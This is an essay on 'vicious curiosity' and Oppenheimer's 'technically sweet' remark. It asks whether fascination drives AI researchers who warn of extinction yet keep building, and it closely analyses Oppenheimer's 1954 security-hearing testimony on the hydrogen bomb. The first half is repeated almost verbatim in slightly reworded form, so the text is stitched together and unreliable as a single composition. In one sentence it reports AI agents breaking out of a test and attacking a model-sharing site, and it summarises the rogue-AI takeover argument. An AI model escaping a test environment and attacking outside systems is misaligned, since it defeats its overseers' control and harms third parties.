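# Vicious Curiosity and the Pull of the "Technically Sweet" in AI Research

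## What are "vicious curiosity" and the "technically sweet", and why are they raised about AI?

Vicious curiosity is a desire to find things out, or to make things work, that has become a character flaw. "Vicious" is used in its older sense, "of the nature of a vice", rather than to mean cruel. "Technically sweet" comes from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He remarked in 1954 that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about its use afterwards. The phrase now describes any technical idea so elegant and workable that people find it hard not to pursue. Douglas's *The Bitter Aftertaste of "Technical Sweetness"* describes the moment when a puzzle's pieces all fit "beautifully and functionally together". Vicious curiosity would be a flaw in the person who cannot leave such a puzzle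 alone.

Both ideas come up about artificial intelligence because some of the people building it also warn that it is dangerous. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at those two companies, resigned and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten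 years above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected these posts and similar ones, most of them from people who still worked at the companies.

That Saturday the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By the end of the month they had released several more models that seemed to beat their own earlier records, according to a LessWrong forum post (rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*). The journalist Derek Thompson had already written that most of the people who publish these warnings then go back to work and build more powerful AI. He compared them to drivers who beg for the brakes while pressing the accelerator (Thompson, 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*).

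One proposed explanation is that the work is too fascinating to stop. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, used to answer questions about the danger by paraphrasing Oppenheimer. The signatories of the July statement instead blamed competition, which puts any company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026) gives reasons of principle in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and fears that authoritarian governments will build it if careful people do not. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons physicists kept building a weapon they feared. Several of the reasons he found do not involve curiosity, such as the belief that the bomb was inevitable or that the enemy would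 get it first. Money is another possible motive, though Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, which, if he means it, rules money out in his own case.

### What "frontier AI" and "catastrophic risk" mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Amodei judges that the models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, Kahn (2026) reports that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, arrived with the help of AI in November 2026, and that a report the same month on how far AI is speeding up AI research alarmed many in the industry. Amodei dates the acceleration to the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation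 of AI.

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of humanity permanently losing control to AI systems. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, spoke of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and said that most people could die (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) summarises the usual argument for the danger, in which an AI far more capable than people goes rogue, gains power, and destroys humanity because doing so is convenient for its goals, much as humans have wiped out other species without malice. Well-informed people disagree intensely about how plausible this is.

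The accusation against the builders does not depend on that argument, though. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence, but he still blames the companies' obsession with it for reckless experiments. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, refers to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. However, Newport describes a conviction that humanity's fate depends on winning a race, which is different from delight in a neat solution, and a researcher could easily have either one without the other.

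### How a trait that people praise could be a vice

A vice is a settled trait of character that leads a person to want, judge or act badly. Someone who keeps quiet about a mistake out of fear has done something bad, but they are a coward only if fear makes them act this way repeatedly. A coward may no longer recognize the feeling as fear.

Philosophers usually approach the idea through virtue. Annas (2023), writing in the Aristotelian tradition, treats a virtue as a disposition to think, reason, feel and act in certain ways, which people develop through practice and by learning from others who already have it. People plausibly develop vices the same way. If so, they could acquire one by working in a laboratory where everyone admires the boldest result.

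Ascribing a trait like vicious curiosity to someone takes a good deal of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003, revised May 2026) calls it reckless to infer a virtue from one act, or even from a run of similar acts, especially without knowing the person's reasons. The same caution must hold for vices, so a researcher who launches one training run that ought to have waited has not shown a vicious curiosity. Hurka (2020), in *Virtues and vices*, reports a more radical doubt. Some social psychologists, the "situationists", hold that character explains less of what people do than we think, and that seemingly trivial features of their situation explain more. On that view, an explanation of the researcher's decision should start with the office, deadline and competitors, and consider character only afterward. Defenders of virtue ethics either dispute the psychology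 or deny that it touches their philosophical claims.

Curiosity is hard to see as a vice because scientists rely on it. Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing before writing about AI, counts it among the traits at the core of his identity, and has asked how he should change his life if pursuing science turns out to be a grave mistake.

One answer is that a person can love a good thing too much compared with other good things. Thomas Hurka's *Vices as Higher-level Evils* treats vices as inappropriate attitudes towards other values, and separates pure vices such as malice from vices of indifference such as callousness and vices of disproportion such as selfishness. Curiosity can resemble selfishness. My own happiness has value, but if I am selfish I weigh it far too heavily against yours. Understanding has value too, and a scientist could want it out of all proportion to the lives at stake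 in getting it.

Followers of Aristotle have a different answer. We say that people are "honest to a fault", or that compassion led them to tell a lie they should not have told, which seems to imply that virtues are sometimes faults. The *Virtue Ethics* entry traces this puzzle to loose usage. A kind child has a kind impulse, which Aristotle called natural virtue, but lacks the practical wisdom to see what matters most in a given situation, and so often does the wrong thing. A scientist's curiosity might likewise be an impulse without practical wisdom. Medieval moralists were harsher, and used the name *curiositas* for an appetite for knowledge that had itself become disordered. If the problem is disproportion, the scientist wants knowledge too much, but if it is missing wisdom, the desire may be fine and the scientist needs better judgment about when to act on it.

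### Three ways in which fascination could do harm

Suppose that some AI researchers really are in the grip of their work. Their fascination could do harm by at least three routes:

- *Overriding*: the fascination wins although the person still admits the danger. A woman who has to drive at dawn knows that she will be dangerously tired, and stays up until three to finish a novel.
- *Distortion*: the fascination lowers the person's estimate of the danger. A buyer who has fallen in love with an old house decides that the crack in the wall is only in the plaster.
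- *Postponement*: the fascination leads the person to put off asking about the danger until the thing is built. A man builds a boat in his cellar and measures the door when the boat is finished.

The behaviour that puzzles Thompson looks like overriding, since people who publish a 10% chance of extinction have plainly noticed the danger. Douglas mostly describes distortion and postponement. She thinks that technical sweetness blinds scientists to what people at a little more distance find obvious, and that the scientists at Los Alamos did not see the moral questions clearly until the bomb worked. So her account does not quite fit the most vocal AI researchers, and using it to explain their conduct would take further argument.

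It matters which of these is going on, because each needs its own kind of evidence and its own remedy. To show that fascination is overriding researchers' beliefs, an investigator has to find a gap between what they believe and what they do, and then show that they had no other good reason for going on. The second step is hard. A researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if she stays in her job and 11% if she leaves, because somebody less careful would take her place. Her own beliefs then favour staying, so fascination isn't overriding them if she stays. The difference between the two estimates would settle the matter, but Hubinger's post, for example, did not include it.

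If overriding is the problem, more information about the danger will not help, because the person already accepts the danger. The woman with the novel needs somebody to take the book away. The signatories of the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, which could be read as a request from people who might doubt that they would stop by themselves. But people trapped in a competition would ask for the same thing, and Leo Gao of OpenAI gave that reason in a comment beside the statement, saying that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

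If curiosity distorts researchers' judgment of a risk, their own accounts are nearly worthless as evidence, because they will sincerely report the lowered estimate. An investigator could instead compare the same people before and after they took up the work, compare insiders with equally knowledgeable outsiders, or run an experiment that stirs people's curiosity and then measures how they judge a risk. Even a gap between insiders and outsiders could mislead, since people who thought the danger large may never have joined. People can also fail to take a danger to heart without being fascinated by the work. Tallarita, who is not building anything, read about the risks of superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered friends about them for years, but admits that the idea has not meaningfully affected his life choices.

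The remedy for distortion is to have someone else do the estimating. Amodei has committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with employee-like access who would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether its models are aligned. This should help against distortion as long as the outsiders don't become captivated by the work too. I expect it to help less against overriding, because preventing that takes someone with the power to say no.

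## What are "vicious curiosity" and the "technically sweet", and why are they raised about AI?

Vicious curiosity is a desire to find things out, or to make things work, that has become a flaw of character. "Vicious" has its older sense here, "of the nature of a vice", rather than "cruel". "Technically sweet" comes from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He remarked in 1954 that when scientists see something technically sweet, they go ahead and do it, and argue about its use afterwards. The phrase now means any technical idea so elegant and workable that people find it hard not to pursue it. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas, in *The Bitter Aftertaste of "Technical Sweetness"*, describes the moment when a puzzle's pieces all fit "beautifully and functionally together". Sweetness is a quality of the problem, while vicious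 curiosity would be a quality of the person who cannot leave such a problem alone.

Both ideas come up about artificial intelligence because some of the people building it warn that it could be catastrophic and keep building it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at those two companies, resigned and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend),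 replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% and added that there was no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected these posts and similar ones, many from people who still worked at the companies.

That Saturday, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Before the end of the month, OpenAI and Anthropic released more models that seemed to beat their earlier records, and rahulxyz (2026) criticized them for it in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) had already written in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that most people who publish these warnings then go back to building more powerful AI.

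One proposed explanation is that the work is too fascinating to stop. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, used to answer questions about the danger by paraphrasing Oppenheimer. Others give different explanations. The signatories of the July statement blamed competition, which puts any company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage. Amodei (2026) gives reasons of principle in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and worrying that holding back would simply leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons why physicists kept building a weapon they feared. Several of those reasons don't involve curiosity, such as the belief that the bomb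 was inevitable or that the enemy would get it first. Money is another possible motive, though Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, which, if he means it, rules money out in his own case.

### What "frontier AI" and "catastrophic risk" mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them, so what counts as frontier changes as the field advances. Amodei judges that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents. In November 2026, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) described the industry as spooked by this proof and by a report on AI speeding up AI research. Amodei dates the acceleration to the summer of 2026 and attributes it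 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of humanity permanently losing control to AI systems. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, spoke of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and warned that most people could die (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) summarizes the usual argument, in which an AI far more capable than people goes rogue, grows powerful, and destroys humanity because doing so is convenient for its goals, much as humans have wiped out other species without malice. Well-informed people disagree intensely about how plausible this is.

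The accusation against the builders does not depend on that argument, though. The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks nobody knows how to make a superintelligence, but he still blames the companies' obsession with it for reckless experiments. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, refers to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. However, Newport describes a conviction that humanity's fate depends on winning a race. That differs from delight in a neat solution, and a researcher could easily have either one without the other.

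### How a trait that people praise could be a vice

A vice is a settled trait of character that leads a person to want, judge or act badly. Keeping quiet about a mistake once, out of fear, is bad, but it doesn't make someone a coward unless fear leads them to act this way repeatedly, perhaps without their noticing the fear any more.

Philosophers usually approach vicious curiosity through the concept of virtue. Julia Annas (2023), writing in the Aristotelian tradition, treats a virtue as a disposition to think, reason, feel and act in certain ways, which people develop through practice and by learning from others who already have it. Vices plausibly develop the same way. If so, a laboratory where everyone admires the boldest result could instill a vice in people who arrived without it.

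Ascribing such a trait to somebody takes a good deal of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), it would be reckless to infer a virtue from one act, or even several similar acts, especially without knowing the person's reasons. The same caution must hold for vices, so launching one training run that ought to have waited does not show that a researcher has a vicious curiosity. Thomas Hurka's *Virtues and vices* (2020) reports a more radical doubt. Situationist social psychologists hold that character explains less of what people do than most of us suppose, and that seemingly trivial features of the situation explain more. On that view, one should consider the researcher's office, deadline and competitors before the researcher's character. Defenders of virtue ethics either dispute the psychology or deny that it affects their philosophical claims.

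Scientists rely on curiosity, so it seems odd to call it a vice. Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing before he wrote about AI, counts curiosity among the traits at the core of his identity. He has also asked how he should change his life if pursuing science turns out to be a grave mistake.

On one account, curiosity can be vicious because a person can love a good thing too much in comparison with other good things. Hurka's *Vices as Higher-level Evils* treats vices as inappropriate attitudes towards other values, and separates pure vices such as malice from vices of indifference such as callousness and vices of disproportion such as selfishness. Vicious curiosity resembles selfishness. A selfish person's happiness has value, but he weighs it far too heavily against everyone else's. Similarly, understanding is worth having, but a scientist could want it out of all proportion to the lives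 at stake in getting it.

Followers of Aristotle have a different answer. They think people speak loosely when they call someone "honest to a fault" or say that compassion led a friend into a lie, so these phrases don't show that virtues are sometimes faults. A kind child has a kind impulse, which Aristotle called natural virtue, but often makes a mess of things because the child lacks the practical wisdom to see what matters most in a given situation. A scientist's curiosity might be the same sort of impulse, without the wisdom to guide it. (Medieval moralists were harsher, and used the name *curiositas* for an appetite for knowledge that had itself become disordered.) The choice between the two answers has practical consequences. If the trouble is disproportion, the scientist wants knowledge too much, but if it is missing wisdom, the desire may be fine and the scientist needs better judgment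 about when to act on it.

### Three ways in which fascination could do harm

Suppose that some AI researchers really are in the grip of their work. Their fascination could do harm by at least three routes:

- *Overriding*: the fascination wins although the person still admits the danger. A woman who has to drive at dawn knows that she will be dangerously tired, and stays up until three to finish a novel.
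- *Distortion*: the fascination lowers the person's estimate of the danger. A buyer who has fallen in love with an old house decides that the crack in the wall is only in the plaster.
- *Postponement*: the fascination leads the person to put off asking about the danger until the thing exists. A man builds a boat in his cellar and only then measures the door.

The behaviour that puzzles Thompson looks like overriding, since people who publicly put the chance of extinction at 10% have plainly noticed the danger. Douglas mostly describes distortion and postponement. In her account, technical sweetness can distort scientists' judgment by blinding them to what people at a little more distance find obvious. She also thinks the scientists at Los Alamos postponed the moral questions, which stayed out of focus until the bomb worked. Her account therefore does not quite fit the most vocal AI researchers,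 and using it to explain their conduct would take further argument.

Aristotle would have hesitated to call overriding a vice. Virtue ethicists follow him in calling people "continent" if they feel a temptation and resist it, and weak-willed if they give in against their better judgment. Aristotle distinguished weakness of will from vice proper, in which the person's judgment is bad too. By that standard, distortion is closer to a true vice than overriding is. The broader definition of vice, which includes traits that lead people merely to act badly, covers both.

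Each of these needs its own kind of evidence and its own remedy. To show that fascination overrode researchers' judgment, an investigator has to find a gap between what they believe and what they do, and then show that they had no other good reason to continue. That last step is hard. For example, a researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if she stays in her job and 11% if she leaves, because somebody less careful would take her place. Her own beliefs then favour staying, so there is nothing for fascination to override. An investigator would need to know the difference between the two numbers, and Hubinger's post, for example, gave only one.

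If overriding is the problem, more information about the danger will not help, because the person already accepts the danger. The woman with the novel needs somebody to take the book away. Signatories of the July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. One could read this as a request from people who doubted they would stop by themselves, but people in a race they would gladly leave would ask for the same thing. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the latter reason in a comment published with the statement, saying that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

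If curiosity distorts researchers' estimates of danger, their own accounts are close to worthless as evidence, because they will sincerely report the lowered estimate. An investigator would need to compare the same person before and after taking up the work, compare insiders with equally knowledgeable outsiders, or run an experiment that stirs people's curiosity and then measures their judgment of a risk. Even a gap between insiders and outsiders could mislead, since people who thought the danger large may never have joined. People can also fail to act on a danger they know about without being fascinated by the work. Tallarita, who is not building AI, read about the risks of superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered friends about them for years, but admits that the idea has not affected his life choices in any meaningful way.

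The remedy for distortion is to have someone else do the estimating. Amodei has committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with employee-like access who would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether its models are aligned. This should help against distortion as long as the evaluators do not become captivated by the work too. It would probably do less against overriding, because preventing that requires someone with the power to say no.

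The evidence that researchers postponed a question about danger is mostly when they first asked it seriously, and whether the work could still have stopped then. The remedy is to ask before starting, and to settle in advance which answers would end the project. But there can be good reasons to ask late. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks; he compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Pachocki, in an essay summarised in Parekh (2026), *AI: OpenAI's 'Alien Mind' Essay*, describes AI systems as grown rather than designed, and large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who ran them. If that is right, some questions about the danger can't be answered until somebody builds the system. People who just wanted to see what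 happens would give the same reason for waiting, and the dates would be the same either way. A better test might be whether researchers can name, beforehand, a result that would make them stop.

### Why the outcome does not settle the charge

An accusation of vicious curiosity is a claim about a researcher's motives. Hurka (2014), in *Virtuous Acts, Virtuous Dispositions*, sets out a view drawn from the British philosopher W. D. Ross that the virtuousness of an act depends on the desire behind it and not on its effects. If the same is true of vice, the charge can apply to a researcher whose work turns out well. Suppose a researcher skips a safety test because she cannot wait to see what the new model will do, and the model turns out to be harmless and helps to cure a disease. She was lucky, but the charge still holds. Now suppose another researcher weighs the danger for months, listens to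 people who disagree, and continues because she has good grounds to think that stopping would make things worse. If her model then kills a great many people, she has made a terrible mistake, but she did not act from vicious curiosity.

People have sometimes caused great harm without any obvious bad motive. According to Nielsen, the inventors of asbestos products, DDT, leaded gasoline and CFCs all meant to help humanity, but millions suffered. Nielsen also describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons but got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would stay inert, and the fallout killed people. That mistake alone is not evidence about anyone's character.

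Some philosophers put less weight on motive. Timothy Perrine's *Value Approaches to Virtue and Vice* distinguishes theories on which virtues are valuable in themselves, theories on which they are valuable for what they bring about, and hybrids of the two. Somebody who judges traits by their results would look at what a trait usually produces, so one researcher's lucky result would not show that curiosity is good. The long record of good that curious scientists have done would count heavily in curiosity's favour, but it would be irrelevant to somebody who judges by motive.

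## What did Oppenheimer say, and what did he mean by it?

Outsiders can rarely see a scientist's motives, but Oppenheimer described his own in sworn, transcribed testimony at a hearing on whether the US government could still trust him. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, suspended his security clearance. A three-man board under Gordon Gray heard the case in private for four weeks in April and May 1954, then voted two to one against him. The Commission upheld the decision by four to one, citing his "defects of character", as McMillan (2018) recounts in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

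Wellerstein (2015) judges in *Oppenheimer, Unredacted* that Oppenheimer's worst problem was having lied to security officers years earlier about a friend who had sounded him out on passing secrets to the Soviet Union. But the government also accused him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, which physicists expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bombs of the day. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for it, told the board that the United States could have had it about four years earlier if people like Oppenheimer had lent even moral support after the war (Time, *The Oppenheimer Case*). Oppenheimer denied ever talking anybody out of working on the bomb, or wanting to. The board still found his conduct "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt" (Time, *A Matter of Character*). Everything he told the board about the hydrogen bomb, including the two remarks about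 sweetness, could therefore affect whether he got his clearance back.

We can be fairly sure of the wording of those remarks. The Commission published a censored transcript in June 1954, and sixty years later the US Department of Energy released the full text as *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. Both remarks read the same in the full text as in the 1954 version, which Polenberg (2002) abridges in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. The stenographers did make mistakes, such as recording Oppenheimer's doubt that you can "make an anomalous rise twice" when he was probably talking about an omelet (Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*). But they probably didn't mishear "technically sweet", because he used nearly the same words on two days.

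### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, whether it was doing enough, and in particular whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Physicists had discussed this bomb, which they called the "Super", since 1942 without finding a design that clearly worked.

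Eight of the panel's members met on 29 and 30 October. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) urged the Commission to expand and improve its stock of ordinary atomic weapons, but no member would endorse giving the Super high priority. The members thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though nobody could be sure of any design without building and testing it. They could not tell whether it would destroy more per dollar than existing bombs. They also warned that, once the ignition problem was solved, the only limit on its explosive power would be what an aircraft could carry, and that a bomb delivered by ship would not have even that limit.

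Money and materials came into it as well. Gordon Dean, who sat on the Commission at the time, told the hearing that nobody had known whether the attempt would cost the country 20 plutonium bombs or 80, and that it might have failed after two or three years anyway. (Wellerstein found those two numbers among the passages that the censor cut in 1954.)

The eight agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment", but disagreed over how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed a majority annex saying that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide", and that it "should never be produced". They argued that if the Russians built one, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex calling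 the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their language was stronger, but their renunciation was less firm, because they wanted it to depend on whether the Soviet government would join in.

Neither annex relied on the bomb being impossible, and the signatories had just put the odds of success above one half. Oppenheimer had not always wanted to stop it. Eight days before the meeting, he wrote to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member, that he was not sure "the miserable thing" would work, or would reach a target "except by ox cart". Yet he added that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", because they had always known it had to be done. He was frightened that the country would commit itself to the Super as the way to keep the peace. That position is compatible with opposing a crash programme, but it is hard to reconcile with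 the annex's statement that the bomb "should never be produced". Roger Robb, the lawyer who questioned him for the Commission, asked him about this. Oppenheimer first answered that the committee had not meant a permanent opposition. Robb read him the sentence from the annex and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme, and Oppenheimer conceded, "No. It opposed the program" (Time).

President Truman rejected the committee's advice. On 31 January 1950 he announced that the United States would try to develop the weapon.

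### The invention of 1951

For more than a year the work went badly. Dean recalled that every result was discouraging, while ordinary atomic bombs kept improving. In the spring of 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new way to build the weapon. Wellerstein writes that weapons physicists saw it as completely different from the approach considered in 1949. Oppenheimer told the board that the new ideas were "inventions", not really discoveries, and that from then on the programme was bound to succeed sooner or later.

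In June 1951 Oppenheimer presided over a two-day meeting at Princeton, where Teller presented the idea to the leading people in the field. Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, remembered that everyone left enthusiastic and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Within four days Dean had committed the Commission to a new plant, though it had no money in the budget for one. The United States fired the first device in November 1952.

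### The two remarks

Oppenheimer made his first remark about sweetness on 13 April 1954, while his own lawyer was taking him through the 1949 report. He had just told the board that the committee's advice was not based on doubts about feasibility. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954) records the objection: "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". He thought it was not very meaningful to speculate about what the committee would have advised if it had known what physicists learned later, but he said that in his judgment "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". The debate over its use, he added, starts only once the technical work has succeeded. He said that it had been this way with the atomic bomb, which he did not think anybody had opposed making. He could not well imagine that the report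 would have had the same tone if its signatories had known in late 1949 what they knew by early 1951, though he expected some of them to disagree.

The second remark came three days later, when Gray was trying to find out when Oppenheimer's moral scruples had begun. Oppenheimer said they began when he realised that the United States "would tend to use any weapon we had". Gray suggested that his concern about using the hydrogen bomb must then have grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer called this "the opposite of true", but he shifted the subject slightly, from the bomb's use to its *development*. His feeling about development had become quite different once he saw how to build the bomb, because it was then clear to him that "one had to at least make" it. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" that you could well argue made little technical sense, so you could also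 argue that you did not want the bomb even if you could have it. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The only problems left were the military, political and "humane" ones of what to do with the bomb once you had it.

### Whether the reasoning holds

His reasoning has five steps:

1. The design of 1949 made poor technical sense.
2. While that was so, a person could also argue against wanting the bomb at all.
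3. The design of 1951 was plainly good.
4. So nobody could any longer argue against making the bomb.
5. That left only the question of what to do with it, which came up once the bomb existed.

The fourth step does not follow from the third. A better design answers the doubts about cost, plutonium and whether the bomb would go off, but not the objection that it might become a weapon of genocide. If anything, that objection gets stronger, since a bomb that never works threatens nobody. The second step is strange too, because whether you would want something if you could have it does not depend on whether you can have it.

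Perhaps Oppenheimer was describing how arguments fare in committees. Advisers who tell a government that a weapon is wicked, and that it will probably waste a lot of plutonium, give officials two reasons to say no. If the plutonium objection disappears, only the moral one is left to persuade them. On this reading, "you could not argue" means something like "you could not expect to be heard". This explains the second step better than the literal reading does, although he never spelled it out.

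A missing premise about the Russians might also make the argument work, though Oppenheimer mentioned them in neither remark. In 1949 he had thought that Soviet work would be largely imitative, so American restraint might slow it down. By 1954 he thought that stopping the Russians had probably been beyond American power all along. If any competent physicist could find a good design, renouncing it gains much less than renouncing a dubious one, and someone who hates the weapon could reasonably decide that his own side should have it. Just before the first remark he had said that a view of this kind takes into account what the enemy is likely to do and how far the step is inevitable anyway. Changing his mind for these reasons would be an ordinary response to new evidence, but the reason he gave for his change of feeling was that he had seen how to do it.

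Fascination can override a judgment that a person still holds, distort it, or postpone it. The first possibility does not fit Oppenheimer well, because he testified that by 1951 he had reversed his earlier view that nobody should make the hydrogen bomb. There is also little sign that fascination distorted his view of the danger, since in 1954 he still thought the world would be somewhat safer if both countries could have avoided the weapon.

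The first remark, on the other hand, describes postponing the argument until after the technical success. By Oppenheimer's own account, this postponement was dangerous. Shortly before the second remark, Gray asked whether he sharply distinguished developing a weapon from committing to use it. Oppenheimer answered that there was "a sharp distinction but in fact we have not made it". If a country tends to use whatever it builds, then leaving the question of use until the bomb exists nearly answers it in advance. So his change of mind looks reasonable as far as the technical objections go, but he never explained what had become of the moral objection.

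The design's technical sweetness does not by itself explain why the committee stopped making its moral argument. Oppenheimer told the board that none of the committee's later reports on the hydrogen bomb mentioned the moral and political issues of the two annexes again. The first of those reports came well before the invention of spring 1951, while the project still looked bad. The more likely cause is that the President had decided, and the advisers who had lost the argument went back to advising on how to do the job.

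### Confession, description or defence?

The remarks were useful to him. He needed to show that he had had a respectable reason to oppose the bomb in 1949 and that his opposition had ended, and the change from a bad design to a good one let him show both. Wellerstein notes that even the censor, who tried to hide how the two designs differed, left enough in the text to show that they did, because the difference was clearly part of the case in Oppenheimer's favour. Oppenheimer also had a reason to talk about how attractive the work was, because he was accused of dragging his feet. In June 1954 the Federation of American Scientists reported that most of the scientists' protests it had seen dealt with the charge that he lacked "enthusiasm" for the project. In one of them, the council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who had to fear such charges might give advice that was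 politically safe and technically poor. Dean's recollection that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled", given in answer to Oppenheimer's lawyer, served the same purpose.

However, if Oppenheimer had only wanted to protect himself, he would have done better to claim that the committee had advised against the Super because it wouldn't work. He told the board that this was not the reason and that the committee had disliked the weapon. His wish to protect himself probably explains why he dwelt on the contrast between 1949 and 1951, but it doesn't show that he made the contrast up.

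The longer record of Oppenheimer's views is more awkward for him, because his position on the hydrogen bomb changed repeatedly. Galison and Bernstein warn in *In Any Light* (1989) that historians who rely too heavily on the 1954 transcript end up with two unchanging camps, one for the bomb and one against, when most of the leading scientists changed sides. Oppenheimer supported the hydrogen bomb during the war, and wrote in September 1944 that work on it should go ahead promptly in peacetime. In late 1945, after Hiroshima, he opposed it on moral grounds. From early 1947 to September 1949 he backed the Commission's efforts to develop it, with some doubts, and in October he turned against it again.

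The change of 1951 was Oppenheimer's fourth reversal, and the quality of the design can explain only that one. He told Conant in October 1949 that the Super was technically not very different from what it had been more than seven years before. He wrote that the "climate of opinion" had changed, with Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence promoting the bomb and Congress wanting an answer to the Soviet test. Sweetness may well have moved him in 1951, but anyone predicting his views from the design's sweetness alone would have been wrong for much of the previous decade.

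Oppenheimer expressed no regret in either remark, though people who quote them often sound as if they were quoting a confession. He mostly said "you" rather than "I". His most personal sentence, which he offered as a correction to Gray, was that when he saw how to do it, it was clear to him that one had to make the thing. The first remark reads more like a generalisation about scientists than a confession, and it came from someone who had managed thousands of people at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the bomb. The only evidence he gave for it was the history of the atomic bomb.

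### Did nobody oppose making the atomic bomb?

This is nearly right as a claim about opposition. Galison and Bernstein find that almost no scientist challenged the bomb's development before Germany's defeat, and that doubts surfaced among the project's scientists only shortly before Hiroshima. Even then, few opposed using the bomb on Japan. The best-known exception is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the project before it finished.

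But the scientists had a much more obvious reason to go ahead than technical sweetness. John Lansdale, a wartime security officer who testified for Oppenheimer, recalled that the project's leaders believed the Germans were far ahead and that whichever nation got the bomb first would win the war. People who believed that would have built the bomb whether or not the design was technically sweet.

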